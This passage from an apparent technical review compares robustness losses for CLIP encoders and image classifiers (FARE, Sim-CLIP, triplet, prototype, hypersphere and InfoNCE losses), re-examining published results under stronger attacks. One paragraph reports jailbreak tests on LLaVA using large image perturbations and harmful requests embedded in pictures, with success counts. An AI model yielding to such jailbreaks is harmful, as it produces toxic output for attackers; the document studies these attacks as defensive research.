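Angles concentrate in the same way. In D dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. The image embeddings of CLIP's ViT-L/14 have 768 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 0.036, and about 95% of random pairs would lie within roughly 4 degrees of a right angle. With the vectors scaled to length 1, the same pairs would have Euclidean distances of 1.41, give or take 0.05. The squared distance between unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the two measures rank all pairs identically.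 Switching to cosine discards length but doesn't undo concentration.

Learned embeddings may also fail to meet the conditions. Points that form clusters, or vary mostly along a few directions, behave like points in a space of far fewer dimensions. CLIP's embeddings clearly keep useful differences, since the original encoder classifies most clean images correctly by comparing cosines.

Even if distances did concentrate, it isn't obvious that this would harm FARE. Near-uniform distances make it hard for a search engine to find the nearest of a million points, but FARE's loss shrinks the distance between one attacked image and one target without comparing it to any other distance. The argument would apply better to relative losses, which do compare distances. Distances also varied considerably when Schlarmann and colleagues measured them on 500 ImageNet images. An attack at 4/255 moved the original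 encoder's embeddings by a mean squared distance of 903.8. For the encoder trained with FARE at 4/255, the mean squared distance between the attacked embeddings and the original encoder's clean embeddings was only 81.9.

### Direction, meaning and magnitude

Hossain and Imteaj also say that a Euclidean loss favours pixel-level similarity over meaning. That criticism would be fair for a Euclidean distance between images, but FARE measures the distance between embeddings, so it depends on pixels no more directly than a cosine loss does. The criticism is also hard to reconcile with *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), which fine-tunes CLIP encoders with FARE, among other methods, and finds that robust encoders can make better measures of how similar two images look.

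Their claim that direction carries meaning is sound for CLIP, because CLIP classifies by cosine similarity, but it doesn't follow that a Euclidean loss damages direction. *LORE* compared clean image embeddings with 150 text templates written by GPT-4 and found that fine-tuning with FARE raised the average cosine between an image and its class description. Fine-tuning with LORE, which also uses squared Euclidean distance, raised it further. These results are evidence against the idea that Euclidean training loses semantic content, although a higher cosine with the right description doesn't guarantee a bigger lead over the wrong ones.

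Whether magnitude is a nuisance depends on what reads the vector. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) considers the question for search, where a system scores documents against a query. The dot product factors as

$$q \cdot d = \|q\|_2\,\|d\|_2 \cos\theta$$

For a single query, $\|q\|$ multiplies every document's score equally and can't change their order, but $\|d\|$ can. A cosine loss removes both lengths, and because its gradient has no component along the vector, it also limits what a model can learn to encode in length. In CLIP's classification, the image is the query, so its length doesn't affect the ranking of the classes. LLaVA instead feeds unnormalised image vectors into a learned projection, so doubling a vector changes the input to the language model.

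### Length drift

Schlarmann and colleagues, who proposed FARE, object that cosine similarity ignores the length of embeddings. Their target is TeCoA, an earlier method that trains CLIP on attacked ImageNet images to pick the right class description by cosine similarity. They argue that if embeddings grow or shrink during such training, a model built around the original encoder receives vectors of the wrong length and may perform much worse. They acknowledge that retraining the part that connects the encoder to the language model could solve this, but avoiding such retraining is one of the main attractions of hardening CLIP alone.

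Their measurements fit the argument. With both methods trained at 4/255, TeCoA moved clean embeddings by a mean squared distance of 292.7, and FARE by 47.6. Caption quality in LLaVA followed the same order. On clean images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, LLaVA scored 115.5 with the original encoder, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA. (The score is CIDEr, which rises as a caption gets closer to human-written ones.)

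These results do not isolate the effect of length, however. The 292.7 combines changes in length and direction, which Schlarmann's group do not report separately. TeCoA also uses labels and compares classes, so its embeddings could have moved for reasons unrelated to the cosine. FARE's loss acts only on the class token, but LLaVA uses patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, so even FARE preserves the lengths of those vectors only indirectly.

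The mathematical side of the argument is firmer. A small Euclidean shift, relative to the embedding's length, guarantees a small change in angle, but the converse is false. With ρ = 0.1, *LORE*'s constraint limits a clean embedding's distance from the original to √0.1, or 32%, of the original's length. The embedding's length therefore stays between 68% and 132% of the original's, and its direction turns by at most 18.4 degrees, which keeps its cosine with the original above 0.948. A constraint that only required a cosine of 0.948 would give the same limit on direction and none on length.

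Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose FARE's distance for their text-encoder method, LEAF, for a similar practical reason. They wanted image generators to work with the new encoder without further fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, produced better images with their encoder when the prompt contained character-level attacks. In retrieval, where CLIP matches images and texts by similarity, recall with two characters changed averaged 10 points higher than with the undefended model.

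### Sim-CLIP's loss and the problem of collapse

Sim-CLIP passes a clean image and its attacked version through the same encoder, giving $R_c$ and $R_p$, and minimises

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\cos\big(R_p, \mathrm{sg}(R_c)\big) + \cos\big(R_c, \mathrm{sg}(R_p)\big)\Big)$$

Here sg stands for stop-gradient. The loss uses the value of the vector inside it, but the training algorithm treats that vector as a constant when computing the gradient.

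The stop-gradient is meant to prevent collapse, in which an encoder gets a perfect loss by giving every image the same embedding. Hossain and Imteaj note that earlier unsupervised methods avoided collapse with large batches or a second, slowly updated encoder, both of which require extra memory and computation. They present the stop-gradient as a way to prevent collapse with less of both.

In the form they publish, it can't do that job. Let w be the encoder's weights. The gradient of the plain loss, $-\cos(R_p, R_c)$, has two parts, one that reaches w through $R_p$ and one that reaches it through $R_c$. The first half of Sim-CLIP's loss supplies half of the part through $R_p$, and the second half supplies half of the part through $R_c$. Since both versions of the image use the same weights, these add up to

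$$\nabla_w L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla_w\big(-\cos(R_p, R_c)\big)$$

This is half the gradient of the plain cosine loss. The factor of a half hardly matters, because Sim-CLIP trains with AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. Self-supervised methods that rely on a stop-gradient usually add a small network on one side so that the two halves of the loss differ, but Sim-CLIP's formula has no such network.

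Something else evidently kept the trained encoder from collapsing. The most likely explanation is that training starts from a good encoder, which is very far from a constant one, and stops early, after two passes over ImageNet at a low learning rate.

Besides collapse, the loss also allows the encoder to apply the same rotation to all its image embeddings. Every cosine between a clean image and its attacked version would stay the same, but the images would no longer line up with CLIP's text embeddings. FARE's frozen target prevents this. No term in Sim-CLIP's published loss holds representations close to CLIP's original space, although *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* describes it as another method that does.

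A frozen target can make a pure cosine loss workable, at least without attacks. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) trains an image encoder against a text encoder with fixed weights, so a constant image embedding can't match all the captions. One version of the loss used only the cosine between each image and its own caption. On tests of compositional understanding and LLaVA tasks, it did about as well as a contrastive loss, which also compares each image with other captions. With long captions it did better on MMBench, a benchmark for vision-language models. But accuracy fell by 18.7% on ImageNet classification and 34.0% on Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs. Both losses use cosine similarity, but the first is absolute and the contrastive loss is relative.

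### The reported gains and the attack behind them

Hossain and Imteaj tested Sim-CLIP inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, on 500 attacked images per dataset. With both methods trained at 4/255, LLaVA's caption score on COCO under attack at 2/255 was 108.1 with Sim-CLIP and 100.5 with FARE. With OpenFlamingo the scores were 71.5 and 67.9. On OKVQA, where answering questions about images requires outside knowledge, LLaVA's accuracy at 8/255 was 22.3% with Sim-CLIP and 15.3% with FARE. FARE was slightly ahead in a few cases, all at 2/255. They report an average gain of 3.4 points in zero-shot classification at 2/255.

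These scores are far too high for FARE. With OpenFlamingo on COCO, its scores here are 67.9 at 2/255 and 56.1 at 4/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues, who developed FARE, measured 30.9 and 22.8.

Schlarmann's group also ran a comparison that suggests where the difference comes from. They attacked 200 COCO images with an older method and with their newer one. The older method makes a single attack at full numerical precision, and it left FARE with scores of 67.9 and 55.6. The newer method first attacks at half precision, running 100 steps against each of the five reference captions. It then drops the images whose captions are already badly degraded and attacks the rest again at single precision, starting from the best perturbation so far. This reduced FARE's scores to 30.4 and 21.7 and took about an eighth of the computing time.

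Hossain and Imteaj don't name the attack they used for evaluation, but it was probably the older one, because its scores are almost identical to those in the Sim-CLIP paper. Some of their clean scores are also odd. They write that the original CLIP does best on clean images, yet in their results with LLaVA, Sim-CLIP trained at 2/255 scores higher on all four datasets, for example 125.6 to 121.9 on COCO.

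A weak attack can still rank two defences correctly, but it will bias the comparison towards a loss that makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, as logit squeezing did. When a test shows both methods at roughly double their real robustness, a seven-point lead is weak evidence of which one is more robust.

### What other groups found

The best independent evidence comes from *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), which used both methods as baselines and attacked them with a two-stage ensemble like the one from Schlarmann's group. The table gives LLaVA's COCO caption scores for encoders trained at 4/255. The last row, from the 2026 study *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, reports results under a single 100-step attack.

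| Tested by | Attack | FARE, 2/255 | Sim-CLIP, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | Sim-CLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Imteaj | Not named | 100.5 | 108.1 | 83.5 | 90.3 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | Ensemble | 57.1 | – | 40.9 | – |
| Malik and colleagues | Ensemble | 54.5 | 50.6 | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* | Single | – | – | 67.2 | 60.7 |

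Under the ensemble attack, Sim-CLIP's score at 2/255 is less than half of what Hossain and Imteaj reported, and it no longer leads. It does better on questions about images. At 4/255, Malik and colleagues measured 31.9% for Sim-CLIP and 28.9% for FARE on VQAv2, 21.8% and 18.0% on VizWiz, and 21.5% and 19.1% on OKVQA. FARE led by less than a point on TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image.

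Neither FARE nor Sim-CLIP was consistently better in the other tests either. When the attacker tried to force one of three chosen captions at 8/255, it succeeded in 12% of attempts against FARE and under 3% against Sim-CLIP. In a jailbreak test with very large perturbations (128/255) and 1,200 toxic prompts, LLaVA produced 503 toxic outputs with the original encoder, 422 with Sim-CLIP and 299 with FARE. A jailbreak that embeds the harmful request in the picture itself succeeded about 56% of the time on average against both.

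*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* shows a clearer lead for FARE. At 4/255, FARE's average caption score was 55.0 against 49.4 for Sim-CLIP, and its average accuracy on questions was 30.9% against 28.0%. But this is not really a second test of Sim-CLIP, because the two studies share several researchers, and Sim-CLIP's clean scores and many of its scores under the ensemble attack match to the second decimal. The newer study reports retraining both encoders for larger images, which should have changed those scores, as it changed FARE's.

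Clean performance offers some evidence about length drift. On clean COCO images, Malik's group reports that LLaVA scores 117.3 with FARE and 106.8 with Sim-CLIP. Length drift could explain this gap, but so could Sim-CLIP's lack of a frozen reference. If LLaVA was retrained around each encoder, as the newer study describes, its projection could also have adapted to any change in scale. The simplest check would be to measure the lengths of Sim-CLIP's embeddings, but none of these groups reports them.

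### Changing only the measure

Even if one method reliably outperformed the other, that would not show whether angle or length is the better measure, because FARE and Sim-CLIP differ in more than the measure and the frozen reference. FARE trained with batches of 128 images and Sim-CLIP with batches of 64. FARE's training attack maximises the embedding distance. Hossain and Imteaj define Sim-CLIP's attack as maximising cross-entropy on the true label, but they also say that training discards the labels, so it is unclear what the attack was.

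The closest published comparisons change the measure somewhere other than in the defence's main loss. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* compares cosine similarity with KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, as the loss for the step in which its two encoders learn from each other. With everything else equal, zero-shot accuracy barely differed. The researchers chose cosine similarity because it is bounded and so numerically more stable. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but this comparison does not test cosine similarity against Euclidean distance.

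Malik's group also provide an unintended comparison of squared Euclidean and cosine losses. To see whether robust classifiers would suit LLaVA, they fitted a linear map from each classifier's features to CLIP's embeddings. Malik and colleagues used squared Euclidean distance, while *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* gives a cosine loss for the same step. In both, the large encoders stayed robust after the mapping and the smaller ones did much worse. The choice of loss didn't affect that conclusion, though fitting a linear map to clean images is a much easier problem than adversarial training.

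A direct test would keep FARE's frozen encoder, data and batch size and replace squared Euclidean distance with cosine distance in both the attack and the loss. If attacks and training left every embedding's length unchanged, the identity from the first section shows that squared Euclidean distance would equal cosine distance multiplied by twice the squared length. The Euclidean loss would then differ only in giving more weight to images with long embeddings. Any larger difference would have to come from changes in length, so the better loss for CLIP's zero-shot classification, which ignores length, could easily be the worse one for an unretrained LLaVA, which doesn't.

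## Requiring a margin over a wrong-class example: triplet losses in image classifiers

FARE's loss depends on both the length and the angle of an attacked image's representation, while Sim-CLIP's depends only on the angle. Both measure how far the representation is from where it should be, but not how close it is to wrong classes. A triplet loss adds an example of a wrong class, called the negative, and requires the attacked image to stay closer to its own class than to the negative.

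Mao and colleagues added the negative example because they found that attacks move an image's representation towards the class that the network mistakes it for. They plotted this in two dimensions and, because such plots distort distances, also measured angular distances between the full vectors. In an undefended CIFAR-10 network, images attacked at 8/255 were on average 3.6 times as far from clean images of their own class as those clean images were from one another. Adversarial training reduced the ratio to 1.34 and triplet training to 1.19. With adversarial logit pairing it was 2.31, so the representations in the layer below the logits still moved even though the logits were matched.

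They computed a similar ratio for the false class. When an adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked image, that image was only 1.05 times as far from clean images of the false class as those images were from one another. Triplet training raised this ratio slightly, to 1.09. The ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only misclassified images, and with a linear final layer, an image classified as a bird will usually have a representation similar to those of actual birds.

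### Two displacements, judged both ways

Suppose an attack moves the representation of a truck by 0.5, to a point 0.4 from the nearest bird. In a second network, the attack moves the truck by 5, to a point 7 from the nearest bird. If each network assigns an image to the class of the nearer example, only the second classifies the attacked truck correctly.

An absolute penalty ranks them the other way round. It is 0.5 for the first network and 5 for the second, so training would work ten times harder (by value) on the network that made no mistake. A triplet loss with a margin of 1 gives

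$$\max(0,\; 0.5 - 0.4 + 1) = 1.1, \qquad \max(0,\; 5 - 7 + 1) = 0$$

and leaves the second network alone.

The comparison matters because of where the decision boundary lies. If p and n are the centres of the right and the wrong class, and the classifier picks the nearer centre, the boundary runs halfway between them. The distance from a representation z to that boundary is

$$r(z) = \frac{\|z-n\|_2^2 - \|z-p\|_2^2}{2\,\|p-n\|_2}$$

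and it is negative on the wrong side. The numerator is a difference between two squared distances, which a triplet loss on squared distances controls directly and an absolute penalty leaves out. In the first network the numerator is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. In the second it is 49 − 25 = 24, and since p and n can be at most 12 apart, the truck is at least 1 from the boundary.

This is an idealisation, because real classifiers use learned weights instead of class centres, and a triplet contains single examples. It also assumes that only the classifier's decision matters. LLaVA takes the whole vector from its image encoder as input, so a displacement of 5 could ruin that input even if every bird were 7 away. The triplet loss therefore suits a classifier better than an encoder that other models use unchanged.

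A negative can also prevent collapse. Ghojogh and colleagues describe the first spectral method of metric learning, which learns a distance from pairs of similar and dissimilar examples. Making every distance zero would minimise the distances between similar examples, so the method also requires dissimilar examples to stay some way apart. This requirement is less important for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, which can't separate the classes if all images share one representation.

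### What is relative about the gradient

Write $d_p$ for the distance from the anchor to the positive, $d_n$ for the distance to the negative, m for the margin and w for the network's weights. The gradient of the triplet loss is

$$\nabla_w L = \begin{cases} \nabla_w d_p - \nabla_w d_n & \text{if } d_p - d_n + m > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } d_p - d_n + m < 0 \end{cases}$$

While the hinge (the cut-off at zero) is active, the triplet loss has the same gradient as an absolute pull on the positive plus an absolute push on the negative, so it doesn't push harder when the negative is closer. With a margin of 1 and a positive at distance 0.5 from the anchor, negatives at 0.4 and 1.4 both receive the full push, and a negative at 1.6 receives none.

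The hinge remains relative because it stops the pull and the push together. Two absolute terms with separate thresholds would stop independently, so the pull could continue when the negative was already far away. The choice of negatives is also comparative if the trainer picks the closest wrong-class example. But an absolute push could use the same negatives, so a gain from choosing them well is not necessarily due to the triplet form.

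Squared Euclidean distances show what the combined pull and push do to the anchor. If a, p and n are the three representations, the gradient with respect to a is

$$2(a-p) - 2(a-n) = 2(n-p)$$

and gradient descent moves the anchor parallel to the line from the negative to the positive, straight across the boundary halfway between them. An absolute pull moves it towards the positive itself, and part of that movement may run along the boundary without making the decision any safer.

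### The margin has units

Dividing every representation in the second network by ten reduces the distances to 0.5 and 0.7. Every nearest-example decision stays the same, but the triplet loss rises from 0 to 0.5 − 0.7 + 1 = 0.8. Whether a margin of 1 is large or negligible therefore depends on the scale of the network's representations.

A network can lower an absolute penalty merely by shrinking all its representations, and it can satisfy any Euclidean margin by stretching them, provided the positive is already nearer than the negative. When the negative is nearer, shrinking lowers the triplet loss too. Halving the distances in the first network lowers its loss from 1.1 to 1.05, and collapsing all representations to a point would lower it to 1. Training on triplets that the network mostly gets wrong may therefore reward collapse.

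A scale-free distance rules out both routes. The margin is then a difference between cosines, so the extra angle it requires depends on how far the positive is from the anchor. With a margin of 0.03, the negative must be at least 14 degrees from the anchor if the positive points the same way as the anchor, but only 2 degrees farther away than the positive if the positive is 60 degrees from the anchor.

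### Triplet adversarial training, step by step

Mao and colleagues apply the triplet loss to the penultimate layer. On CIFAR-10, one training step works as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of clean images and attacks each with PGD. The attacked image becomes the anchor.
2. A different clean image of the same class becomes the positive.
3. The trainer draws 500 further clean images, computes their representations and, for each anchor, picks the closest image from a wrong class as the negative.
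4. The network updates its weights to reduce the classification loss on the attacked image, the triplet loss and a penalty on the lengths of all three representations.

With h for the representation, x′ for the attacked image, and $x_p$ and $x_n$ for the positive and the negative, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x', y) + \lambda_1 \max\big(0,\, D(x', x_p) - D(x', x_n) + m\big) + \lambda_2\big(\|h(x')\|_2 + \|h(x_p)\|_2 + \|h(x_n)\|_2\big)$$

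where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and D is one minus the absolute value of the cosine. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda_1$ is 2, $\lambda_2$ is 0.001 and the margin is 0.03. The absolute value is an odd choice, because it treats vectors that point in opposite directions as identical. It makes no difference if the layer outputs no negative numbers, since no two such vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart.

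The attacked image serves as the anchor because it tends to lie near the decision boundary and because the anchor appears in both distances. The attack aims to raise only the cross-entropy, since including the triplet loss would have taken too much computation. The triplet term, like the pairing term in adversarial logit pairing, is therefore computed on images that were not chosen to increase it.

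Cosine losses tend to make representations longer, which inflates class scores and can mask gradients. The length penalty counteracts this. It is also an absolute term, so the full method is not purely relative. None of the ablations removes only the length penalty.

### Random and nearest negatives

The trainer doesn't search the whole training set for the nearest negative, because that would be slow and very hard negatives can also slow convergence. To test whether the search mattered, Mao's group trained a variant with random negatives. They also trained one with the anchor and the positive swapped. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for both variants under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

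| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 1 restart | PGD, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% |
| Triplet, random negatives | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| Triplet, clean anchor | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% |
| Triplet, full method | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

Random negatives seem to add 4.2 points to adversarial training when the attack uses one restart, but the gain is only 0.3 points with 20 restarts. The extra restarts lower the full method's score by 1.6 points and that of adversarial training by only 0.5, so much of the apparent robustness of the variant with random negatives probably came from a loss surface on which attacks with a single restart got stuck. Logit pairing shows the same pattern to a lesser degree.

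On CIFAR-10, the full method beat the random-negative variant by 4.5 points under the stronger attack, almost its entire lead over adversarial training. Adding a triplet loss with random negatives therefore gave little improvement. Mao and colleagues explain that most random negatives already satisfy the margin, so they contribute no useful gradient.

The stopping rule makes this explanation plausible, but it also limits what we can learn from the ablation. When the negative is easy, the loss stops both pulling the attacked image towards its positive and pushing it away from the negative. If most triplets were inactive, the variant was close to plain adversarial training, and its score is little evidence of what the pull could have achieved alone. A better control would keep the penultimate layer, the cosine and the length penalty, and pull each attacked image towards its positive without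 using a negative. Logit pairing can't serve as this control because it acts on a different layer, uses a Euclidean distance and matches each image with its own clean version.

The drop in clean accuracy from 87.14% to 81.02% is harder to explain, since a mostly inactive term shouldn't lower it that much. One unlucky training run may be the cause, since results seem to vary considerably between runs. In a separate experiment on the number of candidate negatives, the model with 500 candidates, the number used for the full method, had 88.32% clean accuracy and 50.46% accuracy under PGD with one restart, whereas the full method had 86.21% and 51.59% in the main comparison.

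That variation also weakens another of their conclusions, that robustness peaks at 500 to 1,000 candidates and then declines because the negatives become too hard. Accuracy under the same attack was 50.71% with 250 candidates, 51.22% with 1,000 and 50.20% with 2,000, and differences this small could be noise. Searching more candidates clearly slowed training, from 1.8 seconds per step with one candidate to 2.7 with 500 and 6.0 with 2,000.

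Negative selection also mattered less in other settings. On MNIST, with 20 restarts, random negatives scored 96.73% and the full method 96.79%, both nearly three points above adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training scored 19.25%, random negatives 19.81%, the full method 20.47% and the clean-anchor variant 20.50%. The triplet models had extra training on this dataset because they started from an adversarially trained network. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the full method gained only 0.55 points under PGD with one restart.

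The choice of margin hardly affected accuracy on MNIST, which stayed between 96.35% and 96.72% for margins from 0 to 0.2. Even with a margin of zero, the loss requires the right class to be nearer than the wrong one, so the ordering may matter more than the size of the gap.

### Other choices of positive and negative

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2019) also uses the attacked image as the anchor, but its positive is the clean original, so the triplet contains the clean-to-attacked distance that an absolute defence would penalise. It draws the negative from the class that the attack reached, which follows the rationale for negatives more closely than using the nearest wrong class. The distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate of the last layer's output, so it depends on that output's scale.

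Li and colleagues' evaluation can't establish much about robustness. It relies mainly on the single-step gradient attack and on C&W, an attack that searches for a small change that causes an error. Models trained against gradient-based attacks had almost no robustness to C&W. They also added the triplet term to existing defences. Adding it to thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a string of binary digits, reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10 under an iterative attack from 20.9% to 13.4%. But thermometer encoding hides gradients, and they acknowledge that other researchers had already broken defences of that kind with attacks designed for them. The lower error rate may therefore only mean that the iterative attack missed more adversarial examples.

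Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, use the angular triplet loss with the clean image as the anchor and a perturbed image as the positive. They also consider invariance attacks, which change an image's true class without changing the model's prediction. For example, a handwritten 3 might become an 8 that the model still classifies as a 3.

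Training a network to ignore changes could make it more vulnerable to invariance attacks. On MNIST, accuracy on these attacks was 85.67% with adversarial training and 82.49% with a triplet term for ordinary adversarial examples. Adding a second triplet term for invariance examples raised it to 87.80%. The formula uses those examples as positives, although by the paper's own definition their true class has changed, so it isn't clear why the second term helps. The paper describes the results as preliminary, and the ordinary attack was again the single-step one.

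### Stopping together or separately

The most direct test of the joint stopping rule comes from image retrieval. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained networks to place similar images close together, so that a system can identify an image by its nearest neighbour. Such networks can handle classes that were absent from their training data.

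The triplet loss was compared with a contrastive loss, which pulls same-class pairs together and pushes different-class pairs apart, usually up to a fixed distance. The contrastive loss is computed on each pair separately, so it is an absolute loss, but like the triplet loss it includes negatives. Both versions used the same architecture, a Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1, and the same kind of adversarial training, in which a single-step attack perturbs the positive.

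At a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), the absolute (contrastive) loss did about as well as the relative (triplet) loss or better on every dataset, measured by the share of attacked images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the right class. On SOP, a collection of product photographs from eBay, the share was 53.6% with the contrastive loss and 39.3% with the triplet loss. The shares were 20.3% and 16.9% on photographs of birds, 56.7% and 54.7% on screenshots of websites, and 35.7% and 36.2% on photographs of cars. A second set of models, trained and attacked with a Euclidean budget on the pixels, gave similar results, with a gap of 14 points on SOP and at most 1.5 points elsewhere.

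The stopping rule may explain the result on SOP. The dataset has 22,634 products, but each training batch contained only 56, with two images of each, so many negatives were probably easy. An easy negative stops the triplet loss from pulling the attacked image and its partner together, while the contrastive loss continues to do so. Panum and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The two losses used different thresholds, 1.0 for the contrastive loss and 0.2 for the triplet loss, both chosen in earlier work for performance on clean images. The main evaluation used only five PGD steps, so it could have missed adversarial examples. Still, unlike the comparison with logit pairing, the experiment uses the same distance measure for both losses and includes negatives in both. Its results provide no evidence that stopping the pull and the push together makes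 a network more robust.

### Prototypes and angular margins

A defence can compare each image with one reference point per class instead of searching for a negative in every batch. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a prototype conformity loss, which encourages each representation to lie near a prototype of its own class and away from the prototypes of other classes.

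The rationale for triplet losses is geometric. The perturbations allowed by the attack budget map each image to a region of possible outputs, and attacks are easier when regions from different classes overlap. If no region extends more than λ from its centre, regions whose centres are more than 2λ apart cannot overlap. But training that separates clean images does not by itself limit λ, the worst-case displacement, so an attack can still cross a wide gap if small changes to the input move the output far enough.

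Hypersphere embedding puts the margin in the classifier itself. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, scale representations and class weights to length 1, so that each class score depends only on the angle $\theta_k$ between the representation and that class's weight vector. The loss takes the form

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

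where s is a fixed scale and m the margin. Subtracting m from the correct class's cosine during training makes the task harder, so the network must win by more. The comparison is relative and scale-free, and it covers every wrong class at once, so no one has to select a negative. It also has no hard cut-off. The gradient fades as the correct class pulls ahead, much as it does in InfoNCE.

Pang and colleagues add this change to existing forms of adversarial training and report consistent gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023), adds two regularisation terms on the angles, on the grounds that existing adversarial training does not use the angles.

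Restricting scores to cosines can affect a model's confidence. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, also measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This gap averaged 21% for robust models but was 70% for the hypersphere model. A missing scale factor would explain much of the difference. With ten classes and no scaling (s = 1), the correct class can't receive a probability above 0.45, however good the representation is. Rescaling the scores reduces the gap without changing any decision.

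### The same methods under AutoAttack

These defences are several years old, and some now have better figures than those in the original papers. The table gives Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for the hypersphere model, whose result comes from *RobustBench*. It also includes two defences for comparison that use neither triplets nor prototypes. One is TRADES, which trains on attacked images and penalises the divergence between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions, so its loss has an absolute term on outputs. Its budget was 0.031, slightly below 8/255. The other is adversarial training with early stopping, which ends training before the network overfits.

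| Method | Network | Clean | Reported under attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Triplet adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.21% | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Prototype conformity loss | ResNet-110 | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Adversarial training, early stopping | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |
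| Hypersphere embedding | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.14% | – | 53.74% |

Triplet adversarial training keeps most of its lead over adversarial training with the same architecture, which shrinks from the 4.8 points that Mao and colleagues measured to 3.4. TRADES is a further 5.7 points ahead, though its clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower. Because the training recipes differ, this does not prove that an absolute term on outputs is better than a triplet term on representations. It does show that a defence can gain more than the triplet loss did without using a negative example.

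The prototype loss has almost no robustness left. Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD on the model with several step sizes. Accuracy was 17.0% when each step was a tenth of the budget and 4.4% when it was twice the budget. They suggest that defences with this pattern distort the loss surface, so that an attack with large steps, which is close to a random search, works better than one that follows the gradient in small steps. Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs, left accuracy at 33.9%, near the published figure. As with logit squeezing, this kind of attack was therefore not a sufficient check for gradient masking.

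Hypersphere embedding still beats early stopping on the same architecture, but only by 0.3 points of robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower. *RobustBench* lists a version of adversarial training by Gowal and colleagues that reaches 56.82%, three points more than the hypersphere model, with the same architecture and no additional data. Choices about how to run adversarial training evidently mattered more than the angular margin.

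Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved a great deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 robust models, published up to 2024, that RobustBench listed for this budget. Their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%, six points above the triplet method. The best model, MeanSparse with a much larger WideResNet-94-16, reached 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images.

The main advances came from improvements to adversarial training rather than from triplet or prototype losses. When *RobustBench* reviewed its leading entries, they were still variants of adversarial training, improved by extra data, early stopping and averaging the network's weights over training. MeanSparse acts on representations, but it does so by suppressing small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network, without a loss that compares an image with a wrong class.

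## Contrasting with many examples at once: InfoNCE and softmax losses

A triplet loss compares the anchor with one negative, and on CIFAR-10 it helped noticeably only when the trainer searched for a negative close to the anchor. InfoNCE compares the anchor with many negatives at once and gives more weight to the closer ones, which makes the search largely unnecessary. If the negatives are descriptions of the wrong classes instead of other images, the formula becomes the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier. TeCoA, the standard supervised defence for CLIP, uses this form of the loss, so it is a relative method.

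### From similarities to weights

Let $s_p$ be the cosine similarity between the anchor and the positive, $s_1, \dots, s_K$ the similarities between the anchor and K negatives, and τ a positive number called the temperature. InfoNCE is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{e^{s_p/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}} = \log\left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{(s_k - s_p)/\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the probability $P_p$ that a softmax gives to the positive, and $P_k$ is the corresponding probability for negative $k$. The loss is relative because the second form contains only the gaps between similarities, so raising every similarity by 0.1 does not change the loss.

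The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_p} = -\frac{1-P_p}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \frac{P_k}{\tau}$$

The pull on the positive equals the combined push on the negatives, and each negative's share of that push is proportional to $P_k$. A hinge loss pushes equally on every negative that violates the margin and does not push on the others.

*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) writes the gradient with respect to the anchor itself. With u for the anchor and v for the other examples, all of length 1, it is

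$$\nabla_u L = -\frac{1-P_p}{\tau}\left(v_p - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k\right), \qquad w_k = \frac{P_k}{1-P_p}$$

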